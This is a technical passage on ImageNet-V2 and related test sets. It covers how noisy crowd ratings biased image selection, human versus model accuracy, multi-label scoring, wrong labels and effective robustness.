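Both averages rose, probably because the new study had more careful workers. It admitted only people with an approval rate above 95 percent on earlier tasks and paid about twice as much. It also shuffled the images for each worker and let nobody rate the same image twice, whereas 5.6 percent of the earlier ratings involved such repeats. The new grids contained more good images, too. None of these changes should favour one set over the other, and removing unreliable workers' data changed the difference between the sets only from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

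Because the new workers might still have judged differently from the old ones, the researchers also looked for the bias in the ratings that Recht and colleagues had collected. They ran three checks:

- **Fewer workers.** They repeated the matching with between five and ten workers per image. The drop in accuracy was about 12 points with ten workers and 14 with five, as one would expect if noise in the ratings makes the new set harder.
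- **Held-out ratings.** They matched images using five workers per candidate and measured the result with the ratings they had set aside. The ratings used for matching averaged 0.71, the same as for the original images, but the held-out ratings averaged only 0.69.
- **A better candidate pool.** They kept only the candidates that at least two of four held-out workers had ticked, then matched again with five other workers. The average rating of the selected images stayed within 0.2 points, but accuracy rose by about 3 points from 62 percent.

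The last check is especially convincing. It used the same workers, task and matching rule, so the rise in accuracy must come from the pool. If the ratings were exact, matching would have produced equally difficult images from either pool.

A team that replicates a dataset can run the held-out test before publishing, though this takes a few extra ratings per image. Engstrom and colleagues also recommend building a statistical model of how both datasets were created, because that is how they found the bias.

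### How much of the drop remains

The next step is to estimate how models would do on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. Let $g(s)$ be a model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 images with true frequency $s$, and $p_{\text{orig}}(s)$ the distribution of true frequencies among the original images. The adjusted accuracy is

$$A_{\text{adj}} = \int_0^1 g(s)\; p_{\text{orig}}(s)\; ds.$$

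With $A_S$ for accuracy on the original test set and $A_{S'}$ for accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the drop splits into two parts:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_{\text{adj}})}_{\text{corrected gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{adj}} - A_{S'})}_{\text{selection gap}}.$$

The selection gap is the part of the accuracy drop associated with the difference in selection frequency, and the corrected gap is the rest. Engstrom and colleagues ignore the sampling error from having only 10,000 new images. For a single model, this error can be about one point in either direction, which is small compared with the whole drop but not compared with the corrected gap.

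The selection gap can be larger than the 4.5-point difference in average selection frequency. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of the images that all annotators select, but only 60 percent of those that 80 percent of annotators select. If 22.5 percent of a test set's images moved from the first group to the second, the average selection frequency would fall by 4.5 points and accuracy by 6.75 points.

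Engstrom and colleagues tested models that scored from 63 to 85 percent on the original ImageNet. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.7 ± 1.0 points on ImageNet-V2, and they used three methods to estimate the gap after correcting for noise in the human ratings.

**Simple reweighting** treats the measured selection frequencies as the true ones. It sorts the ImageNet-V2 images into 41 groups by number of ticks, from 0 to 40, and calculates a model's accuracy in each. It then averages these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the original images. This leaves a gap of 5.7 points. The method needs enough images in each group, but halving the number of images barely changed the result.

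Simple reweighting also matches on noisy ratings, so it has the same bias as the original selection, though less of it with 40 workers than with ten. The remaining gap shrinks as the number of workers grows, both on the new ratings and when the researchers reweight the original candidate pool using the old ratings:

| Workers used for reweighting | Gap for the candidate pool, old ratings (points) | Gap for ImageNet-V2, new ratings (points) |
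|---|---|---|
| no reweighting | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| 40 | – | 5.7 |

**The jackknife** is a standard statistical method for estimating what the result would be with unlimited workers. It leaves out one worker at a time, recalculates the result and averages the recalculations. For an estimate $\hat\theta_n$ from $n$ workers, with $\bar\theta_{n-1}$ the average of the recalculated values, the estimated bias is

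$$b = (n-1)\,(\bar\theta_{n-1} - \hat\theta_n).$$

This works if the bias with $n$ workers is $c/n$ for some constant $c$. The bias is then $c/39$ with 39 workers and $c/40$ with 40. The difference is $c/(39 \times 40)$, and multiplying it by 39 gives $c/40$, the bias that remains with 40 workers. The correction lowers the gap from 5.7 to 4.6 points, but it depends on a very small difference, since leaving out one worker changes the gap by only about 0.03 points on average.

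The jackknife assumes that the bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$. The table suggests that the gap falls faster than this. If the gap followed $a + b/n$, the values for five and ten workers would imply a gap of 6.1 points with unlimited workers, but with 40 workers it is already down to 5.7. The jackknife therefore probably corrects too little, as Engstrom and colleagues also conclude.

**The parametric model** estimates the true selection frequencies directly. It assumes that they follow a mixture of three beta distributions in each dataset and that each worker ticks an image independently with probability $s$. The researchers look for the mixtures that make the observed numbers of ticks most likely. They then fit a smooth curve for $g(s)$ that reproduces the observed accuracies once the workers' noise is added. Finally, they put the curve and the original images' distribution into the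 integral to get the adjusted accuracy.

This curve is steeper than the one from the raw ratings. Some easy images get low ratings by chance and some hard images get high ones, so noise makes easy and hard images look more alike than they are. Correcting for this lowers the remaining gap to 3.6 ± 1.5 points, with the other 8.1 attributed to selection frequency. The result was similar with fewer than half of the workers and with more than four times as many parameters. The margin of error accounts for the choice of images but not for possible errors in the model's assumptions.

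Simple reweighting accounts for about half of the drop, even though it probably corrects too little. The size of the remaining gap, whether nearer to 3.6 or 4.6 points, depends more on the assumptions.

The correction also weakens an argument against overfitting. Before it, each extra point of accuracy on the original images corresponded to 1.13 ± 0.05 points on ImageNet-V2. After it, the slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer clear evidence that better models lose less accuracy on ImageNet-V2. A slope near 1 is still evidence against heavy overfitting, but the same amount of overfitting in every model could explain part of the remaining gap.

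### What the estimates take for granted

All the estimates treat workers as interchangeable, although some tick more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show. Engstrom and colleagues expect that modeling these differences would explain more of the gap, because the ratings would turn out to be noisier than the calculations assume.

The selection gap also includes every difference in true selection frequency, whatever its cause, so the noise from using ten workers per image may not explain all of the gap. Between the two rounds of ratings, ImageNet-V2 went from 2 points above the original images to 4.5 below them. That is a change of 6.5 points, but the held-out test showed a bias of only 2 to 3. Careless workers would not easily explain the rest. If a sixth of the earlier workers had ticked nothing at all, the original images' 85.2 percent would have fallen to 71, as observed,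 but ImageNet-V2's 80.7 percent would have fallen to about 67 rather than the reported 73.

A change in how workers judge images could help to explain this. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the original images had to satisfy both the workers who first filtered ImageNet and those who rated images for the replication, while the ImageNet-V2 images had to satisfy only the second group. If that group shared some quirk, such as a loose idea of what counts as a throne, the replication team would have chosen some images because of it, and a new crowd would rate those images lower. A shared quirk acts like noise in individual workers' ratings, except that asking more people from the same crowd would not reduce it. Measuring its effect would require knowing more about how the first workers judged images.

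The old ratings show that noise could have produced an effect of the right size. Reweighting the candidate pool using ratings from five or ten workers changed accuracy about twice as much as the same step did on the new data. If the full correction were also about twice as large, it would remove 16 to 17 points of the pool's 20.8-point gap, leaving 4 or 5. This is only a rough extrapolation, because the old data have too few ratings per image for a direct estimate.

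A low selection frequency can mean a wrong label, an unfamiliar class or an object that is hard to see. Engstrom and colleagues show a random sample of original images at different selection frequencies. Those that all 36 workers selected clearly fit their labels, while some that nobody selected appear to be mislabelled. Reweighting by selection frequency changes the mix of all these causes at once, so it does not show which of them makes models fail. Recht and colleagues suggest that small objects, photo filters and unusual poses may make models fail on images with low selection frequencies, but they did not test this.

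### Whether harder images are a mistake or a fair test

Engstrom and colleagues agree that models do worse on ImageNet-V2, but dispute that its images were as easy for people as the original ones. Recht and colleagues had already attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and they count any systematic preference for hard images as part of the distribution gap. By that definition, the 8.1 points reflect a real but unintended distribution shift.

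The correction matters more when the drop is used as evidence about robustness. A model that does much worse on one of two equally hard test sets probably depends on details that should not matter, but a model can lose accuracy on a harder set without any such weakness, as in the earlier model of skill and difficulty. The 11.7-point drop is therefore a poor measure of how fragile models are when someone merely repeats the collection procedure. The corrected gap is a better measure, although some of it may be due to overfitting.

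The ImageNet-V2 authors have answered this argument only indirectly in later work. Three of the four co-wrote a large robustness study with Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020). *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* argues that an ideal robust classifier should have no substantial accuracy gap between the two sets, because people thoroughly reviewed the labels in both. Its main text does not discuss the bias in selection frequency. In a later guest lecture on the work of Recht and colleagues, Ludwig Schmidt, one of the ImageNet-V2 authors, still attributed about 11 points to distribution shift and described the sets' selection frequencies as comparable.

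Test sets with reviewed labels can still differ in difficulty. Scores on the three versions of ImageNet-V2 differ by up to 13.9 points, although a perfect classifier would score the same on all three.

Taori and colleagues' other, stronger argument is based on *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which found that five trained people each had scores on the original images and ImageNet-V2 within one point of each other. If the new images are harder for crowd workers but not for trained people, the difference in selection frequency may partly reflect what untrained workers recognise at a glance. Models could then still have a weakness that careful people do not share.

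## Trained people tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2

Crowd workers find ImageNet-V2 images harder to match to their labels than the original ImageNet images. But when Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people on images from both sets, each person's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two sets. Models tested on the same images were 5 to 8 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2. The experiment ran from November 2018 to January 2020, and much of that time was spent deciding which answers to accept.

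### Multi-label accuracy

The team used multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess per image and accepts any valid label. Top-1 accuracy would have been unfair to people, who cannot know which of several objects in an image the label refers to. Top-5 accuracy would have been too lenient, because anyone who recognises a turtle, for example, could name all five of ImageNet's turtle classes and be sure of a match.

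To find the valid labels, the researchers collected the first guesses of 72 models on 20,000 validation images and 20,683 images from the three versions of ImageNet-V2, which gave 182,597 distinct guesses. Three of the researchers, known as A, B and C, spent three months judging every guess. They accepted a label for every object in a scene, and both labels when two classes overlapped. Some images remained unclear, such as a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea. For the hardest dog breeds, the team consulted a dog show judge with 20 years of experience.

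They found more than one correct label on 18.2 percent of the validation images, and these images had 2.3 correct labels on average. A typical model's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy. Peychev and colleagues, who follow the team's scoring recommendations, leave out problematic images, count unclear guesses as correct and average the per-class accuracies.

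### Training and testing five people

All five participants helped write the paper, because the team found it hard to motivate anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of images. They began training in October 2019, using 3,000 ImageNet validation images that were not in the test and no images from ImageNet-V2. They practised on groups of similar classes, such as terriers, monkeys and rays, and learned after each answer whether it was right. They also discussed one another's answers and wrote a 400-page labelling guide with detailed entries for 431 classes. With inanimate objects, the main difficulty is remembering that a class exists, so the labelling program let them search for class names or browse the WordNet hierarchy.

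A, B and C had already seen the test images while judging the models' guesses, so they did not look at the data for six months before training. The team also added two people, D and E, who had never seen the test images.

The test had 1,000 images from each set, balanced across classes and shuffled together. Participants had 28 days and could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. They spent a median of 26 seconds on an image. The whole task took a median of 36 hours, an average of about 65 seconds per image, because a few images took up to 40 minutes.

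The five participants sometimes named classes that no model had guessed, so they reviewed the labels of all 2,000 images again. They could not look up their own answers, and the team mixed in guesses from models. The review added labels to 531 images and changed labels on 239, largely because the participants now knew the classes better.

### How people and models scored

The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent. AdvProp is a network trained partly on adversarially perturbed images, and FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram images.

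| | All images, original | All images, V2 | Drop (points) | Without dogs, original | Without dogs, V2 | Objects only, original | Objects only, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 84.9 | 76.8 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 94.1 | 89.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
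| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

People and models make different mistakes. Leaving out the 118 dog classes raised the people's accuracy on the original images by an average of 1.9 percentage points, but FixRes's by only 0.5. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 images wrong, and 19 of those belonged to object classes. On the 590 object classes, the best person was 4 points more accurate than the best model on the original images and almost 11 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2.

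By 2022, models had passed the best person tested, Person E, on the original ImageNet images. Vasudevan and colleagues compared Person E with a model called Greedy Soups on the same 1,000 validation images, using updated labels. Greedy Soups reached 98.6 percent accuracy and Person E reached 97.4 percent, although Person E was still slightly ahead on objects, with 99.0 percent against 98.8.

### Whether the test could have missed a human drop

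Person A's accuracy fell only from 91.9 percent on the original images to 91.1 percent on ImageNet-V2. If it had fallen as much as AdvProp's on the probit scale, it would have dropped to about 86 percent. A was less accurate than AdvProp and FixRes on the original images but more accurate than both on ImageNet-V2, so a ceiling on the scores cannot explain A's small drop. A ceiling might hide a drop for someone who gets 97 percent right, since that person has few borderline answers to lose.

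The small sample is a more serious limitation. With 1,000 images per set, the 95 percent interval for a person's accuracy is roughly one to two points either way. The five people lost 0.5 points on average, but they all labelled the same images, so averaging their scores does not remove the sampling error from the choice of images. A true drop of up to about 2.5 points is compatible with the data. FixRes's drop of 5.9 points has a margin of about 2.3 points either way. People therefore almost certainly lost less accuracy than the models, but their accuracy may still have differed between the two sets.

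Four of the paper's six authors had created ImageNet-V2, so at least three of the five participants had helped to build it. If they remembered its images, this could have hidden a drop in accuracy. The best check on this is the results for D and E, who lost only 0.9 and 0.7 points.

The final review may have favoured people too. The participants decided together which labels to accept, so if they all misread an image the same way, they could have counted the mistake as correct. Such mistakes are more likely on hard images, and accepting them would hide part of any drop in human accuracy while raising the models' scores less.

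### Why crowd workers and trained people can disagree

The crowd workers had no special training and only had to tick the photographs that showed a named class. An image can get few ticks because its label is wrong, but a trained person who names the actual object is still correct under multi-label scoring. Crowd workers may also leave a photograph unticked because they don't recognise the animal, while the same animal may only slow down someone with a labelling guide.

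There is some evidence that the trained people found the new images harder. The median participant needed a minute or less for 756 of the original images but only 714 of the new ones. If the two sets were equally hard, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The extra difficulty may have slowed people down without making them less accurate.

The models still lost accuracy on the new images that people labelled quickly. FixRes dropped 3.9 points on these, compared with 5.9 on all the new images, and AdvProp dropped 3.6, compared with 5.3. Any easier selection of images would probably shrink the drop somewhat, so the reduction does not measure how much of the full drop comes from images that are hard for people.

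The two findings are therefore compatible, since ImageNet-V2 can be harder for crowd workers who only glance at the images but only slightly harder for trained people with time to think. Shankar and colleagues suggest testing people with less training, which would show how much of the difference is due to expertise.

"Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet" concludes from the human results that a classifier with the same accuracy on both sets must exist. This is right within the margin of error, so the new images and their labels do not make a drop of 5 to 8 points unavoidable. The human results do not explain why models' accuracy drops. Models might be worse at recognising small objects or unusual poses, or they might have adapted to the old test images or to the way ImageNet was labelled. Any of these problems could affect models without affecting people, whose errors came mostly from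 not knowing animal breeds and species. Someone who cannot tell two breeds of terrier apart will struggle with or without an awkward camera angle.

### Whether images with several labels explain the drop

ResNet-50 lost 12.8 points of top-1 accuracy between the full sets but only 8.4 points of multi-label accuracy on the test images, which suggests that missing labels account for about a third of the drop. This estimate is rough because the test sample was small. It also assumes that the 1,000 new images came from MatchedFrequency, although *Re-assessing ImageNet* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the version is unclear. An even mix of all three versions is unlikely, since ResNet-50's average top-1 drop across them is only 4.7 points.

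Anzaku and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 to images with several valid labels. They tested 315 models, whose top-1 accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. When they accepted any valid label, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. For a stricter measure, they compared a model's top $k$ guesses with the labels of each image that had $k$ valid labels, then averaged the results over groups of images with the same number of labels. By this measure, the drop was 0 to 6 points.

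However, the labels for the two sets were made differently. For the original images, the study used ReaL, with at most eight candidate labels per image. The ImageNet-V2 labels came from an earlier project by Anzaku et al., who showed annotators the top 20 predictions from the model EVA-02. Two people labelled each image, and experienced annotators then revised the labels of the 6,425 images where the two disagreed or had left out the recorded label.

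The second procedure found far more labels. About 48 percent of the ImageNet-V2 images have several labels, against 16 percent of the original images in ReaL, and the average image has about 1.9 labels instead of 1.2. In the earlier comparison, which used one procedure for both sets, the shares of multi-label images differed by only 4.4 percentage points. Volkov and colleagues caution that multi-label scoring is permissive. With more labels per image, a model's guess is more likely to count as correct on ImageNet-V2 even if the model is no better at recognising what the image shows.

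Another problem with the stricter measure is that it gives the 237 ImageNet-V2 images with five labels as much weight as the 5,083 with one. Anzaku and colleagues also found that, among images with the same number of labels, models usually matched fewer of the valid labels on ImageNet-V2, so the number of labels cannot explain the whole drop. The 5 to 8 points that remained in the five-person experiment are better evidence, because the same people judged both sets by the same rules.

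Even labels from a single procedure can exaggerate the drop in accuracy once they are out of date. Vasudevan and colleagues found that ViT-3B made more than 900 apparent errors on the ImageNet-V2 images that Shankar and colleagues had annotated. They reviewed 100 of these and judged that 47 were correct predictions or involved problematic labels, close to the 44 percent they had found on the validation set. If a model has apparent error rates of 4 percent on the old set and 9 percent on the new one, and 45 percent of the errors on each are not real, its true error rates are 2.2 and 5.0 percent, and the drop shrinks from 5 points to 2.8.

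### Wrong labels and hard images in ImageNet-V2

In November 2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?* tested 103 classifiers on ImageNet-V2. The 36 that either match images to text or learned from very large image collections averaged 79 percent top-1 accuracy on the validation set and 72 percent on ImageNet-V2. Wrong labels are about equally common in both sets. The relabelling by Anzaku et al. found them on 11.9 percent of ImageNet-V2 images, and ReImageNet found them on 11.1 percent of the validation images its annotators were sure about.

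But models seem to repeat the wrong labels less often on ImageNet-V2. The study's figures imply that a ResNet-50 matched the wrong label on about 40 percent of the mislabelled validation images and 16 percent of the mislabelled ImageNet-V2 images. These matches would add about 4.4 points to its accuracy on the validation set and 1.9 points on ImageNet-V2, so they could account for about 2.5 points of the drop in accuracy between the two sets. A model that had learned mistakes shared by the training and validation sets would be expected to show this pattern. The estimate is uncertain because different people relabelled the two sets.

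Some of the drop also comes from images with a single, correct label. Among the ImageNet-V2 images that the relabelling confirmed as showing only their labelled class, 265 were each misclassified by at least 50 of 66 classifiers. These images make up 2.7 percent of ImageNet-V2, compared with 0.9 percent (444 images) of the validation set. The true difference is probably smaller, because two relabellings had to agree on each validation image, while only one checked ImageNet-V2.

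## Robustness scores computed from ImageNet and its variants

More accurate models tend to lose less accuracy on ImageNet-V2, so a smaller loss does not necessarily mean that a model is more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed effective robustness, which compares each model with others that do equally well on the original images. Researchers still use this measure in 2026. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is usually a few percentage points, and label problems can have effects of about that size.

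### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues give the example of two models. One scores 80 percent on the original test set and 75 percent on the shifted one, and the other scores 90 and 76 percent. The second is slightly better on the shifted set, but only because it is much more accurate on the original set.

To separate robustness from accuracy, they first estimate a baseline $\beta(x)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with original accuracy $x$. They fit this baseline to 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above the baseline:

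$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)).$$

The team fitted $\beta$ on a transformed scale similar to the probit scale, but the line that Recht and colleagues published in percentage points is easier to work with. It predicts that a model that scores 80 percent on ImageNet will score $1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6$ percent on ImageNet-V2. If the model actually scores 71 percent on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

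A test set that is harder for every model lowers the baseline along with the scores, so the noisy ratings that made ImageNet-V2 harder than intended don't make any one model look fragile.

A training method could lower both accuracies and still leave a model above the line, so high effective robustness does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes the same model's accuracy under the shift. On video frames, where a model is scored on its worst prediction among several nearly identical frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50s among them scored 8.5 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50.

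### What Taori and colleagues found

The study tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had been trained or designed to be robust, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were natural shifts, meaning unaltered images from another source. Others were synthetic changes to the original images, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial perturbations.

On ImageNet-V2, almost every model was close to the baseline. The main exceptions were trained on far more than the usual 1.28 million images, and even they were only slightly above it. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the baseline, and a network trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above. However, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below.

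Robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness on ImageNet-V2 poorly. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between the two was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. There were exceptions on other test sets. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

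### Models trained on web images and text

Much larger gains came from models such as CLIP, which learn to match images from the web with their captions. They can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet's labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared the average share of ImageNet accuracy that models keep under natural shifts.

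| Model | Trained on image-text pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Share kept under natural shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | yes | 85.7 | 97.3 |
| ALIGN | yes | 76.4 | 98.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | yes | 75.5 | 93.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | no | 88.3 | 80.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | no | 85.2 | 66.2 |
| ResNet-34 | no | 73.3 | 42.3 |

None of the models with available results kept 90 percent of its accuracy under synthetic changes such as blur and compression. CLIP ViT-L/14 kept 68 percent.

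*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the name "effective robustness" for the share of accuracy a model keeps on the new images. That share differs from effective robustness as used here because it does not control for original accuracy. Two models exactly on the ImageNet-V2 line, with original accuracies of 60 and 80 percent, would score 46.4 and 68.6 percent on the new images. They would keep 77 and 86 percent of their accuracy, so the stronger model would look more robust even though both have an effective robustness of zero.

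This cannot explain the difference between ALIGN and ResNet-34, whose original accuracies are only three points apart. A few percent of wrong labels cannot explain it either, since the table implies that ALIGN scored more than 40 points higher on the shifted sets. Some of the advantage probably comes from the training data, because sketches may not be unusual inputs for a model trained on many drawings from the web.

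ReImageNet's corrected labels can be used to check part of this advantage. Its annotators tagged toys, drawings and other artificial depictions in the validation set, and 410 images with a single valid label have only this tag. Volkov and colleagues found that multimodal language models were 1.3 to 2.3 points less accurate on these images than on all single-label images. The drop was about 4 points for SigLIP and its successors, which match images to text, and between 4.2 and 9.8 points for models that use ImageNet's training labels. With only 410 images, each figure is uncertain by a few points, but the pattern suggests that web-scale models recognise unusual depictions better, even when scored against corrected labels.

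### How labels can create or hide a gain

Labels matter more on ImageNet-V2, where gains are small, but random labeling errors do little harm. If 12 percent of the labels in the new set were wrong and no model ever matched the wrong labels, every score and the baseline would shrink by 12 percent. A true gain of 2.7 points would appear as 2.4.

Label errors that some models match more often than others are a bigger problem. Suppose 4 percent of the labels in a new test set are wrong. If one model matches half of the wrong labels, perhaps because it trained on the same web pages, and the standard models match none, that model gains two percentage points of effective robustness without recognising images any better.

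Mistakes in the original validation set have the opposite effect. A model that repeats them scores higher on ImageNet, which raises the accuracy it is expected to reach on ImageNet-V2. A ResNet-50 appears to match about 40 percent of the wrong labels in the validation set but only 16 percent of those in ImageNet-V2. With these rates, and 12 percent wrong labels in both sets, consider three models:

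| Model | ImageNet (%) | Predicted ImageNet-V2 (%) | Actual ImageNet-V2 (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, repeats 40% of the original set's wrong labels | 80.0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0.0 |
| Web-trained model, repeats 16% | 77.1 | 65.4 | 68.6 | +3.2 |
| Model that repeats 60% but recognises more of the new images | 82.4 | 71.3 | 71.0 | −0.3 |

All three models are equally accurate on the correctly labelled ImageNet images. The web-trained model is no more accurate than the standard one on ImageNet-V2, but it appears robust because it reproduces fewer of ImageNet's labelling errors. The last model has a real advantage of 2.4 points on ImageNet-V2, but reproducing those errors hides this advantage.

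The differences in the example are realistic. On the 625 classes that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, EVA-02 repeated about 60 percent of the rejected labels and GPT-4o about 38 percent. The new labels for the full validation set raised SigLIP's accuracy by 3.0 points, but the four models that use ImageNet's training labels gained an average of only 0.8 points. If researchers corrected only the original set, SigLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 would fall by about $1.11 \times 2.2 \approx 2.4$ points relative to theirs.

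Correcting ImageNet-V2's labels as well would reverse some of this change, because SigLIP's accuracy would rise there too. It would probably not reverse all of it, because models trained on ImageNet seem to repeat fewer wrong labels on the new images, so the correction would remove a smaller unfair advantage.

### Estimates of wrong labels in the variants

Researchers usually test robustness on several variants of ImageNet. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) both use ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in these four and two others, without relabelling them.

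They started with two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and kept only the images on which both gave the same answer. On the ImageNet validation set, this shared answer contradicted the ReImageNet labels on 4.74 percent of images. On ImageNet-V2, it contradicted the recorded label on 11.15 percent of 6,801 images. If the models are wrong together equally often on both sets, the excess must come from wrong labels:

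$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6{,}801 \approx 436 \text{ images}.$$

For variants with fewer classes, the team calculated the ImageNet rate on those classes only.

| Test set | What it shows | Images | Both models agree | Shared answer contradicts the label (%) | Same classes in ImageNet (%) | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15 | 4.74 | 436 | 4.4 |
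| ImageNet-A | photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80 | 2.57 | 433 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | art, toys and other renditions | 30,000 | 22,622 | 4.99 | 2.97 | 456 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 50,889 | 33,120 | 13.38 | 4.74 | 2,861 | 5.6 |
| ObjectNet | objects in varied scenes | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96 | 5.30 | 436 | 2.3 |
| CounterAnimal | animals on usual and unusual backgrounds | 13,334 | 10,444 | 4.76 | 1.95 | 293 | 2.2 |

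Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds. Let $d$ be the share of agreed images on which the shared answer contradicts the label, $q$ the share on which the shared answer is wrong, and $w$ the share on which the label is wrong. Whenever answer and label differ, at least one of them is wrong, so

$$d \le q + w, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad w \ge d - q.$$

The bound is also conservative because it ignores wrong labels on images where the models disagree. But nobody has measured $q$ on the variants, and the team assumed it is the same as on ImageNet.

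This is doubtful for test sets harder than ImageNet, because two models can easily make the same mistake on a misleading picture. If $q$ were twice as high on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet, the estimate would fall from 436 images to 114. The estimate for ImageNet-R would fall to zero if $q$ rose from 3 to 5 percent. A rise of that size is plausible, because GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g were 2.3 and 3.8 points less accurate on ReImageNet's artificial depictions than on its single-label images overall.

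Another weakness of the comparison is that ReImageNet accepts any valid label for an image, while a variant such as ImageNet-V2 records only one. If both models answer "desk" for a photograph labelled "computer keyboard", the answer counts as correct on ImageNet, provided the annotators marked the desk, but as a contradiction of the label on ImageNet-V2. Some of the 436 labels may therefore be correct but incomplete.

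The 4.4 percent estimate for ImageNet-V2 seems low, since annotators in the human relabelling by Anzaku et al. rejected 11.9 percent of its recorded labels. The interpretation is less clear for ObjectNet because its labels come from the way the photographs were taken. A label may therefore be right even when nobody can recognise the object from the picture alone.

### The case of ImageNet-A

The assumption about shared mistakes is least safe for ImageNet-A, because its creators kept only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. This selection can also collect mislabeled images, since a model that names the object correctly is marked wrong if the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measured this effect on the ImageNet validation set. Of the images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of the whole set.

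The study also applied an approximation of ImageNet-A's selection rule to the 10,000 validation images in the same 200 classes. The rule kept an image only if a ResNet-50 misclassified ten crops of it and gave the recorded label a low probability. The share of wrong labels rose from 6.5 percent before selection to 24 percent after. ImageNet-A itself should have fewer wrong labels, because people picked out clear images of single objects after the filtering.

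One annotator judged the labels of 200 ImageNet-A images without seeing any model's answers. The annotator reached a decision on 140 and rejected 10 percent of those labels (95 percent interval, 5 to 16 percent). In a separate control test, the annotator had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 14 percent. Without that correction, the share of wrong labels among all 200 images would be 7 percent if the 60 undecided labels were all correct and 37 percent if they were all wrong.

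These figures are compatible with Volkov and colleagues' minimum of 5.8 percent, but they do not support the method behind it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the same labels. Among the 140 decided images, the models jointly rejected three labels and the annotator rejected 14, but only one label was in both groups. Three images are too few for a reliable error rate, and the annotator may have been wrong about some of them. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as proof that an ImageNet-A label is wrong.

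Volkov and colleagues also conclude that the variants amplify ImageNet's labelling errors, because the shared answers contradict the labels 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on ImageNet. This ratio compares uncorrected labels on the variants with corrected labels on ImageNet, so it would exceed 1 even if the original labels were wrong equally often in both. The human checks show little or no amplification. Wrong labels are about as common in ImageNet-V2 as in the validation set, and the interval for ImageNet-A's error rate includes the 6.5 percent found in the same classes of the validation set.

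Effective robustness on ImageNet-A is also unusually sensitive to ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. In this higher range, a model that gained one point on ImageNet only by repeating errors in the original labels would lose at least eight points of effective robustness.

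By 2026, the best of 103 classifiers matched 91.5 percent of the labels in a sample of 600 ImageNet-A images. If about 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the remaining differences between the top models' scores may mostly reflect which wrong labels each model matches.

### Effective robustness with corrected labels

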